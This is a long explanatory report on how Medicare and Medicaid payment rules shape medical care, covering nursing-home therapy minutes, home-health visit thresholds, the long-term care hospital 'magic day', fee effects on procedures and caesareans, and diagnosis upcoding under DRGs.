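Rahman and colleagues found no break in the trend for hip-fracture patients' ability to dress, wash and move around at discharge. The estimated change was 0.04 points on a scale of 0 to 28. Patients should have fared worse if the lost minutes had been doing them much good. Rahman told the trade publication McKnight's that the result would imply there had been too much therapy before.

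The evidence on hospital admissions was less precise. About 20% of the hip-fracture patients had gone to hospital from the nursing home within 40 days. The estimated change after the reform was a rise of 0.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 2.1. A rise of 2.1 points would mean one extra admission for every 48 patients, a serious harm in exchange for saving 12 minutes a day.

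In the larger study, Prusynski and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and for differences between nursing homes. They found that successful discharges rose by 1.0 percentage point after the reform and readmissions fell by 0.2 points. They point out that outcomes were already improving before the reform, so the earlier trend may explain these gains and hide a small harm. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that most of the lost therapy was badly needed.

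Prusynski and colleagues nevertheless argue that therapy has fallen too far. They used *mediation analysis*, which separates a change's effect through one channel from its effect through all others. They estimated how much therapy fell after the reform and how outcomes differed between otherwise similar patients who received more or less therapy. They multiplied the two to estimate that the lost therapy lowered successful discharges by 4.3 percentage points and raised readmissions by 2.7 points. The reform's total effect was to raise successful discharges by 1.0 point, so on these figures the rest of the reform must have raised them by 5.3 points.

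The comparison between patients is weak because those who are recovering well can manage more therapy and are also more likely to go home, even if the extra therapy doesn't help. Adjusting for health at admission only partly solves this, because some patients with the same initial scores recover faster than others.

If the comparison exaggerates the benefit of therapy, it also exaggerates the benefit of the rest of the reform by the same amount, because the two parts must add up to 1.0. A gain of 5.3 points from a change in payment formulas, with therapy held constant, seems implausibly large. Prusynski and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may explain it, and they describe their results only as associations. The total effect is therefore better evidence about the reform than either of its parts.

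An average can also combine gains for some patients with losses for others. The reform's total effects were most favourable for patients who were least able to look after themselves at admission, while the estimated harm from lost therapy was greatest among patients with moderate impairment. This would make sense if the old rule had imposed long sessions on people too frail to benefit, while some stronger patients did benefit from them. However, the estimates for each group rely on the same weak comparison between patients.

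The current system gives nursing homes a reason to provide too little therapy, because another session earns no extra revenue. In the earlier example, a clinician who received no payment left out two-thirds of the patients who should have had therapy. Since 2018 Medicare has also tied part of nursing homes' pay to their readmission rates, which should discourage the most damaging cuts. However, Prusynski and colleagues report that the programme has not reduced readmissions.

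Most of the therapy cut in the first reduction was probably overuse, at least if the definition of overuse includes the cost of therapists' time. It is much less clear that the later reduction, to 87.7 minutes, mostly cut overuse. Outcomes worsened at the same time, but infections and staff shortages could have caused both that and the loss of therapy.

Medicare still pays nursing homes for each day of a stay after the reform, so they could have responded by keeping patients longer. Rahman and colleagues found no sign of this among hip-fracture patients. The share who stayed more than 40 days fell by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, though missing discharge records near the end of the study may explain that fall.

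### Home-health agencies and the tenth visit

Home-health agencies send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. From October 2000, Medicare paid them a fixed amount for each 60-day episode of care, plus a substantial sum if the patient received at least ten therapy visits. In 2008, Medicare replaced this single threshold with thresholds at 6, 14 and 20 visits, with smaller payment increases between them.

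MedPAC's reports to Congress describe a rapid shift after the thresholds changed. Episodes with 10 to 13 therapy visits became less common, while those with 6 to 9 visits, or with 14 or more, became more common. If agencies had been stopping at ten visits for medical reasons, the new thresholds should have made little difference. Neither a general growth in demand for therapy nor a general effort to economise would explain a fall in the middle range alongside increases on both sides. However, the shift does not show how many visits patients needed.

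Medicare stopped using the number of therapy visits to set home-health payments in January 2020. Therapy visits then declined, but the pandemic began in March, leaving only two months to observe the effect of the new rule alone. The nursing-home reform provides better evidence because it took effect in October 2019 and researchers could compare the outcomes of millions of patients.

Therapists' associations have argued that patients in all these settings benefit from more therapy. They commissioned a study of Medicare data from 2015 and 2016, including 552,000 episodes of home health care and 639,000 nursing-home stays. Skilled Nursing News' *Therapy Intensity Linked to Lower Readmission Rates, Better Outcomes* (2021) reported that patients who received more therapy tended to regain more function. The associations inferred that patients who received the fewest minutes of therapy were at high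 risk of harm. Like the mediation analysis, this inference depends on comparing patients who received different amounts of therapy, and those who received the least may have been too ill to do more.

### Long-term care hospitals and the "magic day"

Long-term care hospitals treat patients who need hospital care for weeks, such as people who cannot yet breathe without a ventilator. When Medicare moved these hospitals to a fixed payment per case in 2002, officials feared that they would admit patients briefly and collect the full amount, the same danger Ellis and McGuire had identified in fixed payments for ordinary hospitals. To prevent this, Medicare paid by the day for short stays and paid the full amount only when a stay reached five-sixths of the average length for the patient's diagnosis group.

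Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, calculated that between 2007 and 2012 Medicare paid a typical hospital about $1,380 a day until the threshold, which fell on average between the 22nd and 23rd days. The payment then jumped by $13,625, or about ten days' pay, and the hospital received nothing for further days.

The jump was larger for patients who had spent more than four days on a ventilator. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a hospital lost $1,406 on average on such a patient who left the day before the threshold, and made $28,328 on one who left the day after. People in the industry called the threshold the "magic day".

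Einav and colleagues found, in about 587,000 stays under the new rule, that the share of patients discharged per day rose from 2% to 9% at the threshold. Eliason and colleagues, using records from 2004 to 2013, found that 6.8% of patients left in the three days before the threshold and 25.7% in the three days after it.

Medicare bases the threshold on how long patients usually stay, so some discharges might have clustered near it anyway, but several findings make that explanation unlikely. In 2002, before the jump existed, the ventilator patients' discharges had no spike. In 2004 the spike was on day 30, and by 2013 both the threshold and the spike had moved to day 27. The spike was largest for patients who went home, the easiest discharges to schedule, and deaths had no spike.

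The jump in discharges was larger at for-profit hospitals, which discharged 9.2 times as many ventilator patients on the threshold day as on the day before, compared with 4.6 times at non-profit hospitals. When either of the two largest chains bought a hospital, the ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.1. Eliason and colleagues cite a 2010 press report about a Kansas hospital that refused to discharge a patient whose doctor and family wanted her to leave. A Medicare inspector found that the hospital had calculated it would lose $3,853.52 by discharging her.

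Subtracting 6.8% from 25.7% suggests an excess of about 19 patients in every 100. This understates the total effect, because hospitals were also keeping patients who could have left a week or two earlier. Eliason and colleagues built a model in which a hospital decides each day whether to discharge a patient, weighing future payments against costs and other considerations. In their simulation of the actual rule, 21% of patients left before the threshold. When they removed the influence of payment on the timing of discharge, 62% left before it, and the average stay fell from 27.6 days to 19.4. The threshold thus affected at least twice as many patients as the spike alone suggests.

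The difference of about eight days is an estimate of how much payment lengthened stays, but those days weren't necessarily all overuse. A hospital that earns nothing for an additional day has a reason to discharge some patients too early, so a few of the days may have been worthwhile.

### Did the extra days harm or help patients?

About 30% of patients die within 90 days of entering a long-term care hospital, so if the timing of discharge greatly affected survival, the effect should be visible. Einav and colleagues followed all patients, including those who had already left, and found no change in the death rate around the threshold. They also examined small year-to-year changes in the threshold. Raising it by one day lengthened the average stay by 0.3 days and had no detectable effect on mortality. They could rule out an extra day in hospital reducing 90-day deaths by more than 4.3% or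 increasing them by more than 1.8%.

These results mean that the extra days did not save many lives, but they do not rule out other kinds of harm. A longer stay exposes patients to hospital infections and keeps them away from home. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Eliason and colleagues claimed that the timing of discharges resulted in "worse outcomes for patients". They dropped this claim from the 2017 version, where they describe the effect on infections, medical errors and deaths in the hospital as an open question. In their simulations, the burden was unequal, with 83% of Black patients staying until the threshold, compared with 78% of others.

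Most patients who leave a long-term care hospital alive continue their care elsewhere, often in a nursing home, so an extra hospital day should be compared with a day of that care. Medicare paid an average of $1,391 a day for long-term care hospitals and $507 a day for nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals. If the patients kept until the threshold would have done equally well elsewhere, most of the extra $884 a day did not benefit them.

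A later study, *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2023), compared areas before and after a long-term care hospital opened. Most of the hospital's patients would otherwise have gone to nursing homes, and they were no better off on any outcome the researchers could measure. The study estimated that Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not sending patients to these hospitals. This suggests that much of the overuse came from admitting patients at all, which an analysis of discharge dates cannot detect.

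### Removing the jump

A payer can eliminate bunching and still have overuse. Einav and colleagues simulated other payment rules using their model of hospitals' daily decisions. The figures below are averages per admission, and the Medicare payments include care after the patient leaves the hospital.

| Payment rule | Average stay in days | Total Medicare payments | Hospital's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
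| Actual rule | 26.8 | $47,796 | $6,518 |
| Higher daily rate, same maximum | 24.9 | $47,877 | $8,991 |
| Same daily rate, lower maximum | 22.3 | $35,399 | −$407 |
| Somewhat higher daily rate, slightly lower maximum | 25.0 | $45,691 | $6,876 |
| Estimated daily cost, for up to 60 days | 40.4 | $51,851 | −$971 |

None of the four alternatives contains a jump in payment. Raising the daily rate shortens stays but saves Medicare nothing, because Medicare pays more for each day before the maximum. Lowering the maximum saves about a quarter of the total but would leave the average hospital with a small loss, so some might close or cut the quality of care. The fourth rule, a compromise, saves Medicare about 4% and slightly increases hospitals' profits.

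The last rule produces by far the longest stays, as the earlier model predicts when the payer covers the full cost of care. Eliason and colleagues found a similar result for a payment of 5% above cost. The spike disappeared, but the average stay increased from 27.6 to 32.4 days, so a researcher who looked only for bunching would wrongly conclude that the problem had been solved.

Medicare revised the rule for fiscal year 2018. It had been paying the lowest of four amounts for a short stay, and replaced this with a single daily rate that blends the rates for long-term and ordinary hospitals (LexBlog). The hospitals' trade association said the change was meant to remove the financial reason to delay discharge (AHA 2017). Eliason and colleagues note that the new rule pays more for stays below the threshold, but that payment still jumps at the threshold.

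Any later change in discharges would be difficult to attribute to this revision alone. According to CMS (2017), which administers Medicare, the programme was also phasing in two payment rates, and only patients who met certain clinical criteria qualified for the standard long-term rate. That gave hospitals a reason to change which patients they admitted as well as how long they kept them.

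## Do higher fees for a procedure lead to unneeded procedures?

Most medical fees have no threshold. A surgeon earns the same amount for every cataract operation, so the fee gives surgeons no reason to aim for a particular number. Researchers therefore can't look for bunching at a threshold and have to compare places or periods with different fees. Such comparisons can mislead, because a payer may set higher fees where care costs more or where patients are sicker. The most useful studies rely on fee changes unrelated to patients' needs.

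### A change in Medicare's map

Medicare calculates most doctors' fees by multiplying three numbers:

fee = conversion factor × relative value units × geographic adjustment

The conversion factor is a national dollar amount, which was $37.8975 in 2005. Relative value units measure the resources a service requires, and the geographic adjustment reflects local wages, rents and malpractice premiums. A service worth 10 units would have paid about $379 where the adjustment was 1 and about $387 where it was 1.02.

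In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89 and based each new area's fee adjustment on average costs across the area. Fees generally rose in rural counties and fell in cities, although neither the patients nor the costs had changed. The fee changes were small, averaging a 1.8% rise in counties where fees went up and a 1.5% fall in counties where they went down. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) used the merger to measure how doctors respond to fees.

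Wisconsin went from eight payment areas to one, while neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout. Clemens and Gottlieb could therefore compare rural Wisconsin with rural Minnesota, and cities with cities, to avoid mistaking a general difference between rural and urban areas for an effect of fees. They used claims for a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Before the merger, care had not been growing faster in the areas where fees were about to rise.

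After the merger, doctors provided more care where fees had risen. For each 1% increase in fees, care per patient rose by 0.8% in the first two years, 2.0% in the next two and 1.5% from 2001 to 2005. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* uses the 1.5% figure for its headline result, that a 2% increase in fees leads to 3% more care. This result is uncertain, because the standard error of the 1.5% figure implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3% to 3.2%. The interval for the middle period, 0.5% to 3.5%, excludes zero. An earlier draft of the paper reported that a 2% increase in fees led to 5% more care.

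Nearly all the extra care came from a shift towards services with more relative value units. Doctors did not see more patients or provide many more services. Some of the shift could be upcoding, since billing an ordinary visit as a complex one also raises the average number of units per service. But upcoding probably doesn't explain the largest responses, which were in procedures such as cataract removal that are hard to record without performing.

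Such elective procedures made up a third of all care but accounted for about two-thirds of the response. Their volume rose by roughly 4% for each 1% increase in fees. Cancer procedures, dialysis and the repair of broken hips responded much less. Clemens and Gottlieb explain the difference by how quickly the benefit of treatment falls from one patient to the next. Once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, further hip repairs would help nobody, but a great many older people could gain a little from cataract surgery. In the threshold model described earlier, many of these people are close to the point at which a doctor decides to treat, so a slightly higher fee leads doctors to treat many more of them.

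Fees can also affect urgent care when doctors have a choice of treatments. There is little doubt that a heart-attack patient needs treatment, but which treatment to use may be unclear. *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management* (Coey, 2015) compared private insurance plans that paid doctors different amounts for the same services. Invasive treatments made up a larger share of heart-attack treatments under plans that paid more for them, even after Coey adjusted for differences in diagnoses and providers.

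### Did the extra care help patients?

If higher fees mostly bring in patients who expect a modest benefit, some of the extra care may not be worth its cost. Clemens and Gottlieb looked for evidence in two groups of patients.

They had records of 475,834 people with lower back pain. Higher fees led to more office visits and more physical therapy, which they say has minimal evidence of effectiveness. They found no clear increase in spinal injections or surgery, which carry greater risks. We would expect this pattern if doctors care about both their patients and their income, but the estimates for injections and surgery were too imprecise to rule out a response as large as the one for therapy.

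Higher fees hardly changed the total number of MRI scans for back pain either, but they did change who provided them. Among patients who had a scan, a 1% increase in fees raised the chance that someone other than a radiologist provided it by about one percentage point. Doctors who buy their own scanner can refer patients to themselves and earn the fee, and each further scan costs them very little.

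The second group was about 810,000 patients with cardiovascular disease. A 1% increase in fees led to about 0.9% more care for them in the year after diagnosis. The estimated change in deaths within four years was −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.14 to +0.02). Hospital admissions for heart attacks rose by about 0.03 points, although preventing heart attacks is one of the main purposes of the care.

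Even a small reduction in deaths can matter a lot, though Clemens and Gottlieb call these effects economically small. Suppose that outpatient care for a heart patient costs $5,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The extra 0.86% of care would cost $43 a year, or $172 over four years. For 10,000 patients, that is $1.72 million. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about six fewer deaths, at roughly $300,000 per death prevented, which would be hard to call overuse. But the data are also compatible with no effect on deaths, in which case the extra care prevented none.

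The results by age give some reason to suspect that doctors did not direct the extra care to the patients who would gain most. For each 1% increase in fees, four-year mortality fell by 0.13 points among patients under 75. Among older patients, it rose by an estimated 0.1 points or so. That rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups probably was not. Yet the older patients appeared to receive more of the extra care.

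### Caesareans and the fee gap

An obstetrician has to deliver the baby either vaginally or by caesarean section, so the relevant incentive is the *fee gap*, the extra amount a doctor earns for a caesarean. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) cites average Medicare payments to doctors of $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal birth, a gap of $369. A caesarean also takes less of the doctor's time on average, and its timing is more predictable.

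Much of the evidence comes from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, because each state sets its own Medicaid fees. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, studied births from 1988 to 1992 and found more caesareans where the gap between the fees for caesarean and vaginal births was larger. They calculated that Medicaid's smaller fee gap explained between half and three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured mothers.

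Grant (2009), in *Physician financial incentives and cesarean delivery*, repeated the original analysis with the same data and method. Much of the apparent effect came from coinciding trends. If caesareans are becoming more common in a state for some other reason while its fee gap is growing, the fee will appear to be the cause in a simple analysis. The original study had also left out some births by mistake, and including them reduced the estimate further. Grant concluded that a $1,000 increase in the payment for a caesarean raises the caesarean rate by about one percentage point, a quarter of the original estimate. At that rate, a gap of $369 would account for fewer than one caesarean per 200 births.

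Later studies with more data have found results closer to the original one. Alexander (2015), in *Does Physician Pay Affect Procedure Choice and Patient Health?*, collected fee data directly from the Medicaid offices of 36 states and Washington, D.C., for 1990 to 2008. *Hospital and physician prices and treatment choice in labor and delivery* measures the effect of price differences between the two kinds of delivery.

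| Study | Source of the fee gap | Effect of a $100 larger gap on caesareans |
|---|---|---|
| Gruber and colleagues | State Medicaid fees, 1988–1992 | 3.9% more, or about 0.7 percentage points |
| Grant | The same fees | About 0.1 percentage points more |
| Alexander | State Medicaid fees, 1990–2008 | 4% more, in counties with many Medicaid patients |
| *Hospital and physician prices* | Physicians' prices | 1.9% more, or 0.55 percentage points |

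These figures are only roughly comparable, since $100 was worth more in 1990 than in later years. They all have the same sign, but the largest is about seven times the smallest.

Removing the fee gap altogether had little visible effect. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (1996) covers 11,767 deliveries in the year before and the year after an insurer began paying the same fee for vaginal and caesarean births. The caesarean rate fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7%, apparently because some doctors with few deliveries under the plan had left. If the caesarean rate was near the 1989 national figure of 24% and the deliveries were split evenly between the two years, chance alone could have moved the difference by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but the study was too small to rule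 out one of the size that Gruber and colleagues found.

Hospitals have a financial interest in caesareans separate from the obstetrician's fee. In *Hospital and physician prices*, the hospital's payment made no significant difference overall, but it had a large effect among groups of doctors who delivered at only one hospital. Healio's *Financial incentives linked to cesarean section rate* (2021) reports that women were more likely to have a caesarean in hospitals that made more profit on each one. That study compared hospitals from 2010 to 2014, so the cause could run the other way. A hospital that performs many caesareans may learn to do them more cheaply and so earn more on each.

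### More caesareans, fewer infant deaths

Alexander tested whether the fee gap was the cause by looking at births it should not have affected. The gap had no effect on births to privately insured mothers, whose doctors did not receive the Medicaid fee, or on births in counties with a hospital that paid its doctors a salary.

The second of these results fits her explanation less well than it seems to. On average, only 43% of births in those counties took place in the hospital with salaried doctors. Most doctors elsewhere presumably still earned a fee per delivery, so the effect should have shrunk by a bit less than half, not disappeared. Those counties may differ from others in some other way, or the estimate may be too noisy to show a partial effect.

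Alexander also found that infant deaths among Medicaid births fell when the fee gap widened. The association was much stronger for pregnancies with known risk factors, which include most of those where a caesarean is medically advisable. Before the change in fees, many of these women may have gone without an operation they needed. The rate of first caesareans was about 30% lower among mothers on Medicaid than among privately insured mothers, although mothers on Medicaid were in worse health on average.

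If Alexander is right, a larger fee gap caused more procedures and reduced underuse. She had no data on the mothers' health, so she could not weigh the infants' gains against the surgery's risks to the mothers. She also had to predict which mothers were on Medicaid from their other characteristics, because birth records did not yet include insurance.

Higher fees can also help patients by making doctors more willing to see them. In *Physician Payments and Infant Mortality*, Currie, Gruber and Fischer found that infant mortality fell between 1979 and 1992 in states where Medicaid fees rose relative to other fees. They concluded that raising fees saved infants at least as cost-effectively as extending Medicaid to more pregnant women, though the results depended on the years they included.

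### When the patient is a doctor

Studies of fee changes show how many extra procedures a higher fee leads to, but not how many procedures would be appropriate. Johnson and Rehavi approached this second problem by studying births in which the mother was a doctor. Obstetricians know that these patients are harder to persuade.

In their model, the obstetrician knows how much each patient needs a caesarean but only guesses whether the patient knows too. Let z be the level of need at which a caesarean becomes the better choice, π the extra profit from performing one, and k the chance that the patient is informed. An informed patient refuses an operation she does not need and thinks worse of the doctor for suggesting it. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean if

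need ≥ z − (1 − k) × π / (2 × k)

Need and profit are measured in the same units. With an extra profit of $360, the obstetrician lowers the threshold by $180 if the patient has a 50% chance of being informed, but by only $20 if the chance is 90%. If caesareans lose money, π is negative and the threshold rises, so uninformed patients get too few caesareans.

Johnson and Rehavi matched California's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with its register of doctors. Among 582,528 first births in families with at least one college-educated parent, 3,286 of the mothers were doctors. In hospitals not owned by an insurer, the doctors' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points, or 7%, lower than that of similar mothers. The whole difference came from caesareans performed after labour had begun, not from other women booking more of them in advance. Comparing mothers within the same hospital reduced the gap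 for these unscheduled operations by only a fifth.

In Texas, where the records also named the obstetrician, mothers who were doctors were 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician. The gap was widest, at three to four percentage points, for doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery. Doctors in other specialties had only slightly lower rates than women who were not doctors. If obstetricians were simply deferring to colleagues, the mother's specialty should have mattered much less.

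About 15% of California births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that in this case paid nearly all its doctors a salary. A caesarean cost these hospitals money and earned the obstetrician nothing extra. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate about five percentage points lower in HMO hospitals than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both. The model predicts this pattern, but only about 520 of the doctors gave birth in an HMO hospital, so chance alone could produce a difference among doctors of about four points in either direction.

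Outside the HMO hospitals, the doctors and their babies also had fewer complications. Serious tears and infections were each about 1.2 percentage points less common among the doctors, and fewer of their babies needed a breathing tube. The doctors were therefore not avoiding surgery by accepting more dangerous labours. Inside the HMO hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had serious tears and heavy bleeding more often than such mothers at other hospitals. The HMO hospitals may therefore have performed too few caesareans, although the women did avoid major surgery.

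Johnson and Rehavi considered several other explanations. Doctors giving birth might avoid caesareans because time off work costs them more, but self-employed women and business owners had ordinary caesarean rates. Doctors were not generally reluctant to accept medical intervention, since they were more likely than other mothers to have labour induced. Obstetricians might fear lawsuits less from a colleague, but the gap in caesarean rates between doctors and other mothers was if anything larger in Texas, where the law was more favourable to obstetricians. Johnson and Rehavi could not entirely rule out that obstetricians took more care with a colleague, which might improve the outcome whatever the method of delivery.

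Johnson and Rehavi conclude that about 10% of caesareans are overuse, more than the 7% in their main comparison. The true share could be higher, because doctors with insurance do not pay the full cost of their own care. But the estimate describes college-educated families, most of whom can easily get a caesarean, and it should not be applied to Medicaid mothers. Too many caesareans among college-educated families and too few among Medicaid mothers would be consistent with both Johnson and Rehavi's results and Alexander's.

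Johnson and Rehavi estimate that the extra caesareans raised obstetricians' income by only about 1%. The shorter and more predictable working hours may matter as much as the fee, and the hospital's interests may matter too.

### Experiments in which the right amount is known

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide how much care each patient needs. In Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen's *How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour* (2011), medical students played doctors and chose how many services to give patients in different states of health. Some earned a fee for each service, while others earned a fixed payment per patient regardless of the number of services, a system called *capitation*. The patients were imaginary, but the students' choices determined how much money went to real patients.

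The students provided significantly more services when they were paid a fee for each one. According to the 2009 version of *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians´ Provision Behaviour*, they provided too many services under fee-for-service and too few under capitation. The experimenters had fixed the benefits in advance, so a hidden need could not explain the extra services. The patients' benefit also considerably influenced the students' choices, so they were not simply maximizing their own income.

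Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found that patients who needed many services did better under fee-for-service, while those who needed few did better under capitation. A payer that switches from fee-for-service to capitation can therefore expect to shift the harm from healthier patients to sicker ones.

Practising doctors respond to such incentives too. *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices* describes an experiment with 50 doctors of Korean medicine, half assigned to capitation and half to fee-for-service. The two groups prescribed similar numbers of treatments when no money was at stake, but the capitation group prescribed fewer once the doctors' decisions affected their earnings. The payment itself, rather than the description of a payment system, seems to have produced the difference. However, the test for whether money had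 widened the gap was only just significant, and the difference does not show which group was closer to the right number of treatments.

Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what restrains or encourages real doctors, such as colleagues, lawsuits and patients' requests. They show that payment alone can cause overuse, but they are a poor guide to how much occurs in clinics.

### When doctors do more after a pay cut

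Lower fees don't always lead to less care. Jacobson and colleagues (2010) found that the use of chemotherapy rose after Medicare cut what it paid for the drugs. Johnson and Rehavi cite this study along with two from the 1990s in which doctors made up lost revenue by providing more care. An income effect could explain the chemotherapy result if the drugs had supplied a large part of oncologists' earnings.

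Between 1970 and 1982, US fertility fell by 13.5%, so obstetricians had fewer births and lost income even though their fees were not cut. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1994) found that caesareans increased more in the states where fertility fell more. There is no obvious reason why women in those states would have needed more surgery, so this is better evidence of unneeded procedures than a response to fees would be, although other changes in the same states could have contributed.

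NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* (1999) suggests that an income effect is more likely in Medicare than in Medicaid, because some doctors depend heavily on Medicare, while Medicaid patients usually make up a smaller share of a practice. However, Clemens and Gottlieb found that care fell with fees in Medicare too. The fee changes they studied were only about 2%, perhaps too small to alter a doctor's standard of living. Their estimates were too imprecise to show whether doctors reacted differently to gains and losses.

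How much a government saves by cutting fees depends heavily on whether doctors respond by providing more care or less. Clemens and Gottlieb report that federal budget forecasts assumed doctors would recover 30% to 50% of a fee cut by providing more services. If they recovered 40%, a 2% fee cut would reduce spending by 1.2%. If they instead provided 3% less care, as the headline estimate implies, spending would fall by almost 5%. For chemotherapy, a forecast based on that estimate would have predicted less treatment after a fee cut, when treatment actually increased. Even if spending did fall by almost 5%, the government would not know whether patients had needed the lost care.

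### Habit, norms and what patients want

Payment explains only part of why doctors perform too many procedures. Keeler and Brodie report in *Economic Incentives in the Choice between Vaginal Delivery and Cesarean Section* that caesareans rose from 5.5% of US deliveries in 1970 to 24% in 1989. According to Johnson and Rehavi, Gruber and Owings found that the caesarean rate rose by one percentage point for each 5% fall in obstetricians' income. Even if income had fallen by 13.5%, as much as births did, this would account for less than three points of the 18.5-point rise.

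A professional norm can also override the fee. For many years obstetricians followed the rule "once a Cesarean, always a Cesarean", and in 2007 only 8.3% of US women who gave birth after a previous Cesarean did so vaginally. Alexander found that the fee gap had no effect on these women. The rule has since come under heavy criticism, so some of their operations may well have been unnecessary. A study of fees would not have detected this overuse, because doctors would have operated at any fee.

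The effect of patients' wishes is harder to separate from the effect of payment. Insured patients have little reason to refuse a treatment that might help, and a doctor who provides it earns a fee and pleases the patient. Johnson and Rehavi's comparison comes closest to separating the two effects, because they found a difference among women who had all attempted labour.

The studies that Johnson and Rehavi cite disagree about whether fear of lawsuits, another common explanation, leads to more caesareans. Two found small increases where legal pressure was greater, one found no effect, and one found a sizeable decrease.

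In 2012 the caesarean rate ranged from 22.6% in Alaska to 40.2% in Louisiana. Johnson and Rehavi doubt that either doctors' incentives or patients' knowledge changed enough during the years they studied to explain the national increase in caesareans. They suspect that hospital policies and standards of care contributed, and note that even a doctor giving birth can depart only so far from standard practice.

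## When does the record change while the care stays the same?

An eye surgeon normally has to remove a cataract to earn the fee for removing it. Under diagnosis-based payment, a hospital can earn more by adding an illness to the patient's record, because the payment depends on the illnesses listed and not on how much care the hospital provides.

### How a recorded complication raises the payment

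Medicare has paid for most hospital stays in this way since the 1980s. The hospital's coding staff read the patient's chart and assign the stay to a *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), of which there were about 500 in the system's early years. Each group has a weight, which is higher for patients who usually cost more to treat. Apart from supplements for teaching hospitals and for hospitals with many poor patients, the calculation is

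payment = hospital's base rate × weight of the group

Many illnesses have two groups, one for patients with a complication and one for patients without. The complication can be a second illness the patient already had. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) gives the 1988 weights for an irregular heartbeat as 0.8535 with a complication and 0.5912 without. At a base rate of $4,376, the 2001 figure for urban hospitals, the hospital would receive $3,735 for a patient with a recorded complication and $2,587 for one without. These dollar amounts are illustrative because they combine two different years, but the ratio between them depends only on the 1988 weights. Recording the complication raises the payment by 44%, even if the patient has the same bed, drugs and tests.

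The extra diagnosis may well be true, because staff had little reason to record a second illness when it earned the hospital nothing. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) reports that Medicare expected some upcoding when it introduced diagnosis-related groups, because hospitals had kept poor records. According to *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015), adding an illness that the patient really has is legal, swapping the main and secondary diagnoses is "semi-legal", and adding an illness that the chart does not mention is illegal. Doctors and nurses can also falsify the chart itself, which an auditor can hardly detect by comparing it with the bill.

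Economists often use "upcoding" for any payment-driven rise in the use of better-paid codes, including some honest corrections. This report has so far used the word only for codes that the facts do not support, but much of the evidence below measures the broader kind.

### The 1988 reform of hospital payment

Hospitals might also respond to a higher price for a diagnosis by treating those patients better. In the standard economic models, a hospital that earns more for heart patients spends more on their care to attract more of them. This is difficult to test because Medicare raises the price for a diagnosis when those patients become more expensive to treat, so prices and spending would rise together even if hospitals ignored prices. Dafny found a price change that was not caused by a change in the cost of treatment.

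Until 1988, the better-paid group in each pair was for patients who had a complication or were over 69. Officials then found that older patients without complications cost only 4% more than younger ones, while patients with complications cost 30% more than those without. They removed age from the definitions and recalculated the weights. The better-paid group's weight rose by 11.3% on average, and the other group's fell by 6.2%. The gap widened by different amounts for different illnesses, so Dafny could check whether coding changed most where the reward had grown most.

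Among patients under 70, the average increase in the payment gap raised the share with a recorded complication by about 1.5 percentage points. Older patients without complications should have moved to the lower-paid group after the reform, but fewer did where the gap had grown more. For the average increase in the gap, the difference was about 2.2 percentage points. Dafny estimated that hospitals gained $330 million to $425 million a year from this recoding.

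The patients' treatment hardly changed. Dafny compared the affected diagnoses with others on total cost, length of stay, operations, days in intensive care and deaths in hospital, and found no general increase in care. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses either. By one estimate, they spent only 13 cents of each additional dollar on patients with the diagnosis it was paid for, and this estimate is probably too high, because rising costs also push up the price. In the published version of the study, Dafny (2005) concluded that hospitals had responded mainly by upcoding.

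However, hospitals spent more on patients whose admissions were mostly elective, and large and teaching hospitals increased their use of intensive care. Hospitals also spent some of the extra money on patients in general, which would not show up in a comparison between diagnoses. The estimates of how care responded to price were also imprecise, so they could have missed a modest response.

It is also hard to say how much of the new coding was false. Complications had no medical reason to become more common in exactly those illnesses where recording them had become more lucrative, but even an honest hospital has most reason to search for overlooked complications where they pay best. Telling false codes from real complications that had been overlooked requires rereading the charts. Dafny cites a study in which expert coders did this for a national sample of records from 1986 and 1987 and attributed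 about a third of the rise in the average weight to upcoding, with a large margin of error.

### Pneumonia and the owner of the hospital

If payment drives coding, its effect should be larger at hospitals that care more about profit. In Dafny's study, the share of younger patients recorded as having complications followed the same trend at all types of hospital until 1987. By 1991 it had risen by about 18 percentage points at for-profit hospitals and about 13 points at others. A former manager at the largest for-profit chain told a reporter that the company rewarded managers for moving patients into the groups with complications.

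Silverman and Skinner's *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* examined billing for pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for patients in the most expensive billing group. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of respiratory patients placed in that group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

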